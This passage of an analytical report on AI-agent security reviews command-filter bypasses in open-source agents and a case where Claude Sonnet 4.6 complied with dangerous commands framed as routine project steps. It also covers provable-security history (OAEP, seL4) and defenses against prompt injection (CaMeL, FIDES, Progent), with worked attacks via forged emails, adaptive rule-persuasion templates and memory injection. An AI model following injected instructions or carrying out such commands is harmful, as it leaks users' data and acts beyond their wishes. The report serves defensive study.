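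| Runs commands in a container | OpenHands, SWE-agent | Protected the computer until the user turned the container off |
| Analyzes the command much as the shell would | Continue | None of 21 ran without permission |

In the table, attack commands got past a filter in five agents. Three others had no filter to bypass, and two were safe in their default configuration. SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026) does not make these distinctions and summarizes the result as a flaw that lets attackers bypass command filters in ten tools.

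Continue, a coding assistant, does best because it accepts false alarms. It asks the user about any command it can't judge in advance and refuses a fixed list of destructive ones. But the "none of 21" result counts commands as blocked even when Continue only asked about them, and most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command when asked. When Adversa AI ran Continue from the command line with automatic approval on, 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run, and the fixed list blocked the other six. Adversa AI also names kinds of command that Continue's analysis doesn't fully handle.

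Continue also asks for approval before running many harmless commands, and Adversa AI acknowledges that these frequent questions lead people to switch on automatic approval.

An attack could succeed only if the model issued the harmful command, the filter missed it, and no one was there to refuse it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused when the researchers asked directly but often complied when the same command appeared to be a routine part of a project. Automated build systems usually run agents without asking for approval because no one is present to give it. The researchers used one model on one type of computer, so the counts show how the filters handled the prepared commands and don't measure how often attacks succeed.

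Adversa sells AI security services and benefits from alarming results. Its *Hermes Agent Security Risks*, a rating on another of its sites, places Hermes in the "Critical" range on all four measures. Adversa's survey of agents is still easier to trust than most vendor research, because the company recorded which version of each agent it tested, published its test commands, and recommends Continue's design, which anyone can copy.

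### Replies and fixes

Adversa AI reports that it received no replies from the maintainers. Those of Hermes and OpenCode had little reason to reply, because their policies don't treat a bypassed filter as a vulnerability. Hermes rewrote its policy at least a month before the survey appeared. It is unclear whether Adversa's finding prompted the rewrite, but under the April policy the same finding would have counted as a breach of a core boundary.

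By November, Hermes' filter converted commands to a standard form before comparing them with its patterns. This deals with part of the cause, although Nous Research doesn't connect the change with GuardFall. The company warns that the rules users write to block commands are "not a complete shell interpreter". In the default mode, a second language model now judges the commands that match a pattern. Commands that match no pattern apparently never reach that model, whereas Claude Code's auto mode sends most commands to its classifier.

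### Frank policies and risky defaults

The Hermes rewrite is a good argument for frank scope statements. Nous Research called its own filter "structurally incomplete" a month before the survey showed the same thing, and the bypass would have posed little risk to a user who had followed the policy and isolated the whole agent. The policy also defines failure as an escape from that isolation, so a researcher can prove it wrong. Microsoft's promise that successful injections would not affect Copilot's customers was more reassuring but turned out to be false. Nawi calls the Hermes policy "an honest framing" in *Running Hermes Agent in the Cloud Safely*, a post that also promotes an add-on approval layer called Node9.

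The same post shows how much work the policy leaves to the user. It says that before running Hermes in the cloud, users should choose a form of isolation, list the permitted callers, restrict network traffic, and read the code of every add-on. A paper on OpenClaw from IMDA, a Singaporean government agency, likewise tells users to add their own access controls, such as limits on who can post in a channel the agent reads. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls agent security "a shared responsibility" in which developers, deployers and users each make "deliberate choices".

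Users can't make a deliberate choice about a risk they don't know about. SECURITY.md is written mainly for people who report flaws, and someone who installs an assistant to manage their messages has little reason to open it. No one seems to have measured how many users read it, but many Claude Code sessions used to start with every check skipped, which isn't encouraging.

The objection is to the defaults, since a project can be frank about its limits and still start users in a safe configuration, as the open-source code editor Zed does. By default, Zed uses the operating system to stop its agent's command and web tools from writing outside the project or making network requests. The agent can ask for more access but has to give a reason. The sandbox works only with some shells on Windows, and Zed warns that it may contain bugs and can't prevent misuse of access the user has granted. Even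 so, Zed users start with a restriction that Hermes and OpenClaw users have to find and switch on.

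## OAEP encryption: a security proof with a gap

Cryptographers regularly claim to have proved that an encryption scheme is secure, and some designers of LLM agents, including CaMeL's, now make related claims about the rules that limit an agent. Nobody claims this for a command filter or a classifier. A proof is attractive because it covers every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has tried. OAEP (Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding), a way of preparing messages for encryption, had such a proof. The proof did not cover the strongest standard kind of attack, although experts believed for seven years that it did.

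### What a reduction proves

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. When cryptographers call such a scheme provably secure, they usually mean they have a reduction, a procedure that would turn any successful attack into a solution to a mathematical problem that researchers believe is hard. If an attacker could break the scheme in time T with probability ε, the reduction would solve the problem in time T′ with probability ε′. So if nobody can solve the problem that fast with that probability, nobody can carry out the attack.

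The result depends on an assumption, a definition and a model of the attacker. The assumption is that the problem is hard. For RSA, the most widely known public-key method, the problem is to undo a calculation that raises a number to a power and keeps the remainder after division by the product of two secret primes. Anyone can do the calculation, but the best known way to undo it is to find the primes.

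The definition states what counts as a break. For encryption it is usually a guessing game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which it was. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

|Pr[correct guess] − 1/2|

and the scheme is secure if this is negligible for every efficient attacker. The game is stricter than asking whether an attacker can recover the whole message. Someone who can only tell an encrypted "yes" from an encrypted "no" still wins it.

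An attacker model specifies what the attacker can see and do. In an adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack, the attacker can submit any ciphertext (encrypted message) except the target and receive its decryption, both before and after seeing the target. The model allows this much access because servers decrypt whatever strangers send them, and their responses reveal information about the result. In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older format for RSA encryption by learning only whether each ciphertext was valid. In a weaker model, nicknamed the lunchtime attack, the attacker can request decryptions only before seeing the target.

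### The 1994 scheme

Provably secure encryption existed by the early 1990s, but it was too slow to use, and the fast methods had no proofs. Bellare and Rogaway (1994), in *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption*, set out to get both. Their scheme applies a trapdoor permutation f, a function such as RSA's that is easy to compute and hard to undo without the private key. Before applying f, the sender mixes the message x with a fresh random string r, using two hash functions, G and H:

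s = (x ‖ 00…0) ⊕ G(r)

t = r ⊕ H(s)

y = f(s ‖ t)

Here ‖ joins two strings, and ⊕ gives a 1 at each bit where two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere, so applying it twice with the same string restores the original. The recipient undoes f to get s and t, computes r = t ⊕ H(s), and then computes s ⊕ G(r) to get the message and the zeros. If the zeros aren't there, the recipient rejects the ciphertext.

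The proof treats G and H as random oracles, meaning functions whose outputs are completely random. This is an idealization, because real hash functions are fixed programs. Under this assumption, Bellare and Rogaway proved that OAEP is "plaintext-aware", which roughly means that an attacker can't produce a valid ciphertext without already knowing the message inside. They also stated that the scheme was "secure against chosen-ciphertext attack", but didn't prove this or make clear whether they meant adaptive attacks. A 1998 paper strengthened the definition of plaintext awareness so that it did imply adaptive security, but called OAEP plaintext-aware without showing that it met the new definition.

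Meanwhile, RSA-OAEP, the version that uses RSA as f, became the industry standard for RSA encryption.

### The missing case

A reduction has to run the attacker and decrypt the ciphertexts it submits, but it doesn't have the private key. In Bellare and Rogaway's argument, the reduction instead keeps a list of every value the attacker looks up in G and H. An attacker almost always has to look up G(r) and H(s) before it can make a valid ciphertext, so the reduction can search the list for a pair that produces the submitted ciphertext and recover the message. If no pair fits, it rejects the ciphertext, as the real recipient would almost certainly do.

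In 2001, Shoup, in *OAEP Reconsidered*, pointed out that this can fail once the attacker has the target ciphertext. Whoever encrypted the target also looked up G and H, at values r\* and s\* that are not on the attacker's list. Suppose the attacker manages to construct a ciphertext from

s = s\* ⊕ (Δ ‖ 00…0)

t = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) ⊕ H(s)

where Δ is any string other than all zeros. The recipient would compute t ⊕ H(s) = t\* ⊕ H(s\*) = r\*, the same random string as in the target. Removing G(r\*) would leave x\* ⊕ Δ followed by the correct zeros, so the recipient would decrypt it, and the attacker could cancel Δ to obtain the secret message x\*. The reduction would reject the same ciphertext, because the attacker never looked up G(r\*).

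In Shoup's illustration, the attacker can build this ciphertext because it can already undo f. A working reduction should be able to use such an attacker to undo f, which is its purpose, but this one gets no information from the attacker.

Shoup then proved that no "black-box" reduction can repair the proof while assuming only that f is hard to undo. Standard reductions are black-box, meaning they use the attacker and the permutation only through their inputs and outputs. Shoup described a hypothetical setting in which some permutations are hard to undo but OAEP is insecure with them. A black-box proof would apply in that setting too, and its conclusion would be false.

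Shoup stressed that none of this was an attack on RSA-OAEP. The original argument still covered lunchtime attacks. Products that used RSA-OAEP were as hard to break as before, but their makers had less reason to think they were secure.

### The repair

Shoup proposed a modified scheme, OAEP+, that is about as fast as OAEP and has a complete proof. He also sketched a proof for RSA-OAEP when RSA raises numbers to the power 3, though not for the more popular power 65,537.

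Soon afterward, Fujisaki, Okamoto and colleagues gave a proof that covers every power in *RSA–OAEP is Secure under the RSA Assumption*. They assumed that an attacker who sees y can't find even the s part of the input to f. An attacker who doesn't know s\* can't predict H(s\*), and so can reuse r\* in a new ciphertext only by luck. This assumption is stronger than the original one for permutations in general, but equivalent to it for RSA, because anyone who could find s could use it to find the rest of the input.

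In 2011, Gilles Barthe and colleagues published a proof under the same assumption, with every step checked by computer, and corrected small mistakes in the earlier versions. RSA-OAEP thus has the security that people had attributed to it, but "essentially by accident, rather than by design", as Shoup put it. Someone who had trusted the general claim and combined OAEP with a different permutation might not have had that security.

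### The case against "proof"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes have collected many more proofs whose guarantees were overstated. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is "often of limited relevance" to the security of public-key systems. In *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019), they review fifteen years of their papers on the subject. They grant that proofs rule out some kinds of attack and force designers to be precise. They object to calling the result a proof of security, because people outside the field take that to mean certainty.

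Koblitz and Menezes single out ten flawed proofs, including OAEP's, for protocols that are or were important in practice. They blame the pressure to publish. Conference reviewers work to short deadlines, and the proofs are usually in appendices that reviewers aren't expected to read. But much of Koblitz and Menezes's criticism concerns proofs whose mathematics is correct.

In some of these, the description of the protocol is incomplete or wrong. When two Bluetooth devices pair, they exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates, and derive a shared key. Both devices then display a six-digit number, and the owner confirms that the numbers match. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell published what he called a "rigorous proof of security" for this procedure. In his version, the number depended on both coordinates of each point, but in the standard it depended only on the first. Nine years later,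 Biham and Neumann showed that an intruder between the devices could tamper with the second coordinates unnoticed. In a quarter of cases, both devices would then share a key the intruder knew. The attack worked on all Bluetooth implementations.

Other proofs rest on definitions that leave out what real attackers can observe. In 2001, Manger attacked a version of RSA-OAEP using either the time a system took to reject a ciphertext or the content of its error message. Information leaks through a system's physical behavior or error reports are called side channels. The definition behind the OAEP proofs assumes that an attacker learns only that a ciphertext was rejected, so no theorem about RSA-OAEP ruled out Manger's attack.

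The encryption of web traffic went through this several times. SSL and its successor TLS, the protocols that protect web connections, padded each message to fill a whole number of blocks. In 2001, Krawczyk proved the method in TLS 1.0 secure and assured readers that existing implementations were safe, but his model left out the padding. Two years later, other researchers recovered parts of messages by learning whether a server had rejected an altered ciphertext for bad padding or for failing an integrity check. TLS 1.1 made the two rejections take almost the same time. In 2011, a new proof showed that the revised method was secure if the attacker couldn't tell why a message had failed, but a 2013 attack exploited the small timing difference that remained. TLS 1.3 replaced the method with GCM, whose published proof had also turned out to contain an error.

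The 2011 proof was more useful to engineers than Krawczyk's because it came with a warning that it might not apply if an attacker could distinguish the two kinds of failure. Engineers could tell from this exactly what they had to prevent.

A correct reduction can also be too loose to mean anything for the key sizes in use. Koblitz and Menezes measure looseness by the tightness gap:

(T′ × ε) / (T × ε′)

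If the gap is 2^40, the theorem guarantees only that breaking the scheme is at least a trillionth as hard as the underlying problem. Some researchers took a result about the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits, to mean that it could safely output 9 bits per step when based on a 768-bit number. When Koblitz and Menezes put those numbers into one of the best available bounds, the limit on the attacker's running time came out negative, so the bound guaranteed no security.

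The repaired OAEP theorem has a milder form of this problem. Fujisaki and colleagues' reduction finds the hidden part s in a time of roughly

T′ ≤ T + q_G × q_H × T_f

where q_G and q_H are the numbers of times the attacker computes G and H, and T_f is the time for one RSA calculation. If an attacker computed each hash function 2^60 times, the reduction could need about 2^120 RSA calculations. By the usual estimates, known methods break 1024-bit RSA in about 2^80 steps and 2048-bit RSA in about 2^112. Such an attacker would therefore contradict nothing that anyone believes about RSA at those sizes, and the theorem doesn't rule the attacker out. Shoup made a similar point about his own general reduction for OAEP+, which he considered too inefficient to give a meaningful guarantee for 1024-bit RSA. He described the one for RSA-OAEP as significantly less efficient still.

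Nobody seems to have found an attack on RSA-OAEP that exploits this looseness, but the signature scheme MQDSS did turn out to be weaker than intended. Its designers chose a set of parameters meant to withstand 2^128 steps of work, and in 2019 other researchers showed how to forge a signature in 2^95. The attack doesn't contradict the scheme's proof, which didn't cover any specific choice of parameters.

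### The defense of rigor

Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, replied that Koblitz and Menezes' claims were "utterly wrong". His main argument is that a designer's intuition is little help against an attacker, who acts after the design is finished and looks for a situation the designer did not expect. Experience is a fair guide in most fields because they study normal behavior. In cryptography, a valid deduction is more reliable because it covers every attack within the definition, including those the designer never imagined.

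Goldreich agrees that people have broken schemes that came with proofs, but he blames the definitions. Some texts, for example, defined encryption as secure if an attacker couldn't find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends every message unencrypted satisfies that definition. He thinks the main advance in cryptography since the early 1980s was working out what to prove. He considers mistakes in proofs a reason to be more careful with them. He also agrees that it matters how tight a reduction is, and regrets that theorists often ignore this.

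Goldreich is most persuasive on examples that look artificial. Koblitz and Menezes tend to be reassured when the only known counterexamples to a method are contrived. Goldreich answers that unrestricted chosen-ciphertext attacks once seemed contrived too, but later turned out to harm real systems.

Koblitz and Menezes consider the random-oracle idealization fairly harmless, because more than two decades of effort have produced only artificial failures. Goldreich would prefer to abolish it, because people mistake a useful sanity check for evidence of security. By his standard, even the machine-checked OAEP proof is no evidence that a product using an ordinary hash function is secure.

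The history of OAEP partly supports both sides. The scheme withstood attack without a valid proof, for reasons its designers had not identified, which fits Koblitz and Menezes' emphasis on sound engineering and attempts to break systems. But Shoup found the gap by reading the proof closely, and the repair identified the property of f on which security depends. Anyone who wants to use OAEP with a function other than RSA needs to know that property, and testing RSA-OAEP would not have revealed it.

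Both sides dislike the phrase "provable security". Koblitz and Menezes want cryptographers to stop using it. Goldreich finds it odd because it suggests that one could properly call a system secure without a proof. Jonathan Katz, commenting on Lipton (2010), *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, wrote that cryptographers who care about practice already understand the limits of proofs and see them as "an essential first step". That may well be true, but customers who read "provably secure" in a product description are unlikely to know those limits.

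### seL4 and Spectre

Researchers have also tried to prove that operating systems are secure. In 1976, Gerry Popek told a summer study group that his team hoped to prove one system's kernel secure within two years. He wrote down a formula that was supposed to mean that the kernel leaked no data. Lipton, who was in the audience, proved it on the spot at the blackboard. The formula was true of every possible program, so proving it for this kernel would not have shown whether the kernel leaked data.

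The proofs for seL4, a small kernel designed for systems that need strong isolation, establish much more. In 2013, researchers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4's C implementation lets information pass between programs through storage, such as shared memory, only where the security policy allows it.

Five years later, other researchers disclosed Spectre, a flaw in many modern processors. To save time, these processors guess what a program will do next and start the work early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. Another program can detect these traces by timing its own operations, and so learn secrets from a program that the kernel is supposed to keep separate.

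In *SoK*, a survey of guarantees in software security, Böhme (2024) goes too far in writing that Spectre "violates the verified property" of seL4. By Böhme's own description, the property concerns storage, and Spectre leaks information through timing. The 2013 proof already excluded the fine-grained timing of the hardware. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumption that the hardware model captures every relevant channel, and adds, "We know this not to be the case". The theorem is still true, but a program running on seL4 can lose secrets through a channel that the theorem doesn't cover.

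The same list includes about 340 lines of low-level code on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of startup code, all of which the proof assumes to be correct. The project presents the list as an advantage because someone deciding whether to trust the kernel can examine a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines. That is a good argument if people read the list. *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*, an announcement about a newer family of processors, reports a proof that the kernel stops programs from obtaining information without authorization. It mentions assumptions, but readers have to follow a link to learn that timing is excluded.

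*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes an effort to extend the proof to timing. The kernel has to give each program its own share of the hardware or, where it can't, clear the hardware and wait for a fixed time before another program runs. The Intel-type and Arm processors examined in earlier tests had no instruction for clearing some of their internal state, so software alone couldn't close every timing channel. An experimental processor developed with ETH Zürich now has the missing features. The proof is unfinished, and it will apply only to hardware with those features.

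### How a true proof can accompany an insecure system

Spectre succeeded despite a true theorem because the theorem's model of the hardware was incomplete. A theorem's security goal can also be incomplete. The standard definition of a secure digital signature, from 1984, requires that nobody can forge another person's signature. It doesn't rule out someone creating a new key that makes another person's existing signature look like their own, because nobody had a reason to try this with handwritten signatures. In 2015, researchers found that a draft protocol for Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, would have let an attacker use this method to obtain a certificate for any website. The developers fixed the protocol before release.

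A reduction also remains valid if its assumption is false, because it proves only that the scheme is secure if the problem is hard. Koblitz and Menezes describe an encryption scheme based on a new problem, with parameters that were supposed to require at least 2^80 steps to break. Attacks on the problem recovered the private key in 5 minutes for one set of parameters and 30 minutes for another.

Many proofs consider a single user, but real attackers can try everyone at once. Small chances add up across users, as they do across repeated attempts on one product. If the risk per person is one in a billion, the chance that an attack succeeds against at least one person is no longer small for a service with hundreds of millions of users.

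The program that runs may differ from the one in the theorem. Böhme gives the example of SHA-3, a highly regarded hash function. A memory error in its most widely used implementation let attackers defeat the function and run their own code. Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, can also introduce flaws. They speed programs up by removing steps that don't affect the result, and some of those steps may be there for security. A compiler can remove such steps even if it has been proved to preserve the program's results.

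Changing a system to get a better proof occasionally makes the system worse. Ordinary RSA signatures with a fixed public exponent resist an attack in which someone creates a new key to claim another person's signature as their own. Gennaro, Halevi and Rabin designed a variant whose proof doesn't need random oracles, but Koblitz and Menezes found that anyone can attack it this way with almost no effort.

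## CaMeL and other defenses that enforce rules outside the model

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL and makes the same kind of claim for it that OAEP's designers made for their scheme: under stated assumptions, certain attacks cannot work, however persistent the attacker. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) points out that the CaMeL paper argues for the system's security from its design but does not prove it, then uses a proof checker to work out what several such designs can guarantee.

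Like CaMeL, two other systems, FIDES and Progent, use ordinary program code to limit what a misled model can do.

### How CaMeL carries out a request

CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two language models. One, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other, the quarantined model, reads outside text but has no tools and can only return data of a requested type, such as a date. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It tags every value with its origin and permitted readers, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

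Suppose a user asks for the budget to go to the address in Priya's last email, and an attacker has forged that email.

1. The planner writes a program that fetches the email, extracts an address from it, fetches the budget and sends the budget to that address.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and tags its text as coming from outside.
3. The quarantined model reads the text and returns an email address. The interpreter tags the address as coming from the email.
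4. The interpreter fetches the budget, whose tag lists the people who may read it.
5. Before the message goes out, the policy compares the address with that list. The interpreter then sends the message, blocks it or asks the user.

An ordinary agent might follow an instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox. CaMeL's program sends one file in one message, and the email can't add a step because the planner finished writing the program before the interpreter fetched the email.

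The attacker can still choose the address. Hidden text may mislead the quarantined model, or the forged email may give the attacker's address as Priya's, in which case no model has made a mistake. The interpreter blocks the message or asks the user if the policy allows only the finance team to read the budget, but it sends the budget to the attacker if the policy accepts any address the program supplies.

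If the user had asked for a summary of the email, the attacker could have influenced the summary's wording, for example to make it report an overdue payment. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude attacks whose only result is misleading text.

CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add actions to the program and that no value reaches a tool if its tags violate the policy. Outside text can still affect which planned actions run when the program contains a condition. For example, the program might add a meeting to the calendar if the email requests one.

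The guarantee assumes that the interpreter works correctly, that every action passes through it, and that the tags and policies are right. It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. A user who pastes a stranger's text into the request gives that text directly to the planner.

A program can also leak secrets through the conditions it branches on. Dongol models a program that asks the quarantined model a question about an email and the user's private notes, then sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so they pass a check that tracks only data flow. But an injection can make the answer depend on the notes, so the number reveals one bit of them. CaMeL's strict mode, which Dongol has not modeled, is meant to close this channel by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's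 designers demonstrated two such side channels in their own system, one of which used errors an attacker can trigger.

"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" also reports CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases set in banking, travel, Slack and office work. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

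### FIDES and Progent

Microsoft's FIDES applies information-flow control, which labels data, updates the labels as data are combined, and checks them before the data leave the system. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes its two labels, one for confidentiality and one for integrity. If Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document, and Ben, Carl and Dana another, only Ben and Carl may read a text derived from both. The integrity label marks anything derived even partly from an untrusted source as untrusted.

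The FIDES planner chooses each action after getting the result of the last one, so it can adapt in ways a CaMeL program can't. FIDES stores untrusted text in named variables to keep it away from the planner. The planner can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents.

A typical policy lets the agent send a message only if trusted information determined both the decision to send and the recipient, though the message may contain untrusted text. Under this policy, FIDES would refuse to send the budget to an address taken from Priya's email. A policy can make exceptions for answers from the quarantined model that carry little information. For instance, if that model may only pick one of the user's ten contacts, an attacker can misdirect the budget to one of those ten people but not to an outside address.

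With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When Costa and colleagues turned the policy checks off, every planner they examined, including FIDES, was vulnerable to practical attacks, so FIDES depends on its policies for security. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

Progent, by researchers at UC Berkeley and two other universities, can be added to an existing agent without rebuilding it. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe rules about the names and arguments of tool calls, such as one that allows Slack messages only to Alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes during the task. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not.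 If they wouldn't, Progent applies them automatically. If they would, someone has to approve them. If P₀, P₁, P₂ are successive sets of rules and A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, then

A(P₀) ⊇ A(P₁) ⊇ A(P₂) ⊇ …

until someone approves an expansion. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement.

Monotonic confinement doesn't ensure that the permitted calls are harmless. For example, the initial rules might let the agent send the budget to any address. If the model then reads the forged email and proposes allowing only the attacker's address, Progent applies the change without anyone's approval because it narrows the rules.

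Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. Monotonic confinement rules out nothing when approval is automatic, so the 1.0% mainly reflects how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. The initial rules alone, which GPT-4o wrote before reading any outside text, reduced the rate to 2.5%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

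| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the actions | A planner, before any outside text arrives | A planner, step by step, with untrusted text hidden | The existing agent, step by step |
| What the rules check | Origin and permitted readers of each value | Trust and confidentiality labels | Tool names and arguments |
| What the attacker can still do | Supply false data that the policy accepts | Supply false data that the policy accepts | Use any call that the rules allow |
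| What adoption requires | Rewriting the agent | Replacing the planner | A check between the agent and its tools |

### An adaptive test of Progent

The evidence that these systems stop attacks came largely from fixed test sets, which had also made the twelve defenses in the 2025 retest look strong. Shi and colleagues had tried some adaptive attacks on Progent, which succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an independent test with a different model. Their paper has a general title but evaluates only Progent, not CaMeL or FIDES.

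The study used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. It combined the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings with all of that setting's attack goals. The whole study was run three times. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template meant to persuade the rule-writing model to permit the harmful action by presenting it as a routine step the user had already authorized.

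| | No defense, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeeding: banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Attacks succeeding: Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Attacks succeeding: workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks succeeding: average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User tasks completed: average | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

Progent held up, but the attacker was weak. The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, probably because its disguise also made the agent less likely to carry out the harmful action. Its template never changed in response to failures, unlike the attacks in the 2025 retest. Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that an optimized attack, or one that uses only permitted actions, could still succeed. Their employer, LaunchSafe, benefits from a good result because it is building security tools on this kind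 of enforcement.

The paper describes the rise in banking attacks, from 1.9% to 3.7%, as within one standard deviation. The reported standard deviations are 0.7 and 1.3 points, so the rise of 1.8 points exceeds both. With only three runs, the rise could still be due to chance, but the banking result is weaker evidence of resistance than the average suggests.

Progent blocks any call that its rules don't allow, so unless the software had a bug, which nothing in these results suggests, every successful attack used a call that the rules allowed. The rules were too broad in those cases and probably too narrow in others, since the share of Slack tasks completed fell from 47.5% to 20.8%. Some of the protection on Slack may therefore have come from the agent doing less overall. In banking, the agent completed 31.9% of tasks with and without Progent while the attack success rate fell to a tenth,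 which is better evidence that the rules separated harmful calls from useful ones.

In the workspace setting, Qwen ignored the injections while answering questions about calendars and email even without a defense, so the result can't show whether Progent helped. Excluding workspace, the average attack success rates are 38.7% with no defense, 6.4% with Progent and 4.0% under the adaptive attack.

AgentDojo also barely tests how CaMeL handles open-ended work. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a competing defense, identifies six AgentDojo tasks in which the agent learns what to do only during the task. CaMeL completed none of them, because it writes its program in advance and can't include actions that nobody has named yet. Since only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks are of this kind, the benchmark understates how much a fixed plan limits an agent. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more of these tasks,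 found that nearly all defenses with near-perfect results on earlier benchmarks struggled.

### Noninterference and relative security

Any proof that an agent is secure needs a definition of security. The classic one is noninterference, which requires that a given set of inputs has no effect on a given set of outputs. Protecting an agent's actions this way would mean that untrusted text never influences them, and protecting secrets would mean that nothing a stranger gets back depends on the user's private data, whatever the stranger sends.

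Useful agents violate both versions. Dongol's example is an assistant that answers meeting requests by sending the user's availability. A stranger's email triggers the reply, which contains private data, as the user wants. Costa and colleagues rejected noninterference for FIDES because it would essentially forbid any outgoing call after the agent had read something confidential. They settled for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which restricts the direct flow of data but not what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of tools.

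Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both run the same fixed plan under the same restrictions, but the reference agent's model never follows instructions in outside text. The real agent counts as relatively secure if an injection reveals no more than the attacker could have learned from the reference agent. The idea comes from Spectre research, which compares a processor that guesses ahead with one that doesn't.

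Let L(X) be the set of pairs of secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending some input to agent X and observing the result. Leaving aside some technical conditions, noninterference requires

L(agent) = ∅

and relative security requires

L(agent) ⊆ L(reference)

Suppose a stranger emails the meeting assistant an instruction to send the user's calendar, and it does. Relative security still holds, because the stranger could have obtained the same calendar from the reference agent with an ordinary meeting request. If the assistant also sends the stranger a password reset code, which the reference agent never sends, relative security fails.

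The definition can be too lenient. Suppose an assistant's task is to tell strangers whether their one guess at a four-digit code is right. A stranger can tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them, so L(reference) contains every pair of codes. An injection that reveals the whole code therefore adds no pairs to the set, even though the reference agent would have answered only yes or no. Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which this agent fails because the input used for comparison can't depend on the secret.

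### What Dongol proved and refuted

Dongol's main result is a theorem about systems that permanently revoke tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. If the system revokes every tool that an injection could call, then every fixed plan is relatively secure, provided that each injection causes a single tool call. The model may follow injected instructions at any time, but its timing can't depend on secrets or on which calls the system has refused.

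He also judged whether 25 small example agents are secure. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdict on the other six depends on further conditions, such as what the attacker can observe. Many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example.

| Example agent | What an injection does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizes email and can fetch web pages | Puts an account number in a web address | Leaks |
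| Same, but loses web access on reading the email | Attempts the same call, which the system denies | Secure |
| Sends one approved message with any content | Uses the approval to send private data | Leaks |
| Sends only the exact message the user approved | Can send only that message | Secure unless the attacker can observe timing |
| Marks outside text with spotlighting | Succeeds if the model ignores the marks | Leaks in the worst case |
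| Has two models but no tags | Puts private notes into the reply | Leaks |
| Has two models and CaMeL-style tags | Tries to put private notes into the reply | Secure if the attacker can't see refused requests |

The last agent is secure because the system refuses every reply computed from the private notes, including the one the user asked for. Relative security doesn't measure this loss, because the reference agent has the same restriction. An agent that isn't allowed to call any tools is also relatively secure. Dongol therefore advises checking separately whether an agent can still complete its tasks.

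Claude Code helped generate the theorems and proofs, which take up about 31,600 lines, and the proof checker Isabelle/HOL verified all of them. The remaining doubt, as with OAEP and seL4, is whether the formal model matches a real system. For instance, the theorem assumes that showing the user an answer has no effect an attacker can observe, such as loading an image, and this would have been false for Copilot during EchoLeak.

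Saved memory can break another of the proof's assumptions. Dongol models an attack that Rehberger demonstrated on ChatGPT in 2024, in which a web page stored an instruction in the assistant's long-term memory. A system that restores its tools at the start of each session is still vulnerable if it treats the saved memory as trusted. The proof applies again if the system treats that memory as outside text.

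The theorem covers only leaks, so it doesn't rule out an injection that deletes files without revealing anything. It also excludes agents that choose each action as they go, as most coding agents do, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. It doesn't cover multi-agent systems either. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to such systems and releases a multi-agent version of AgentDojo that others can use to test the extension.

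### Can prompt injection be prevented?

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no fixed policy can stop every attack without also blocking some legitimate actions. Its example is an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The email may contain no hidden instruction for a filter to find. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the statement is true.

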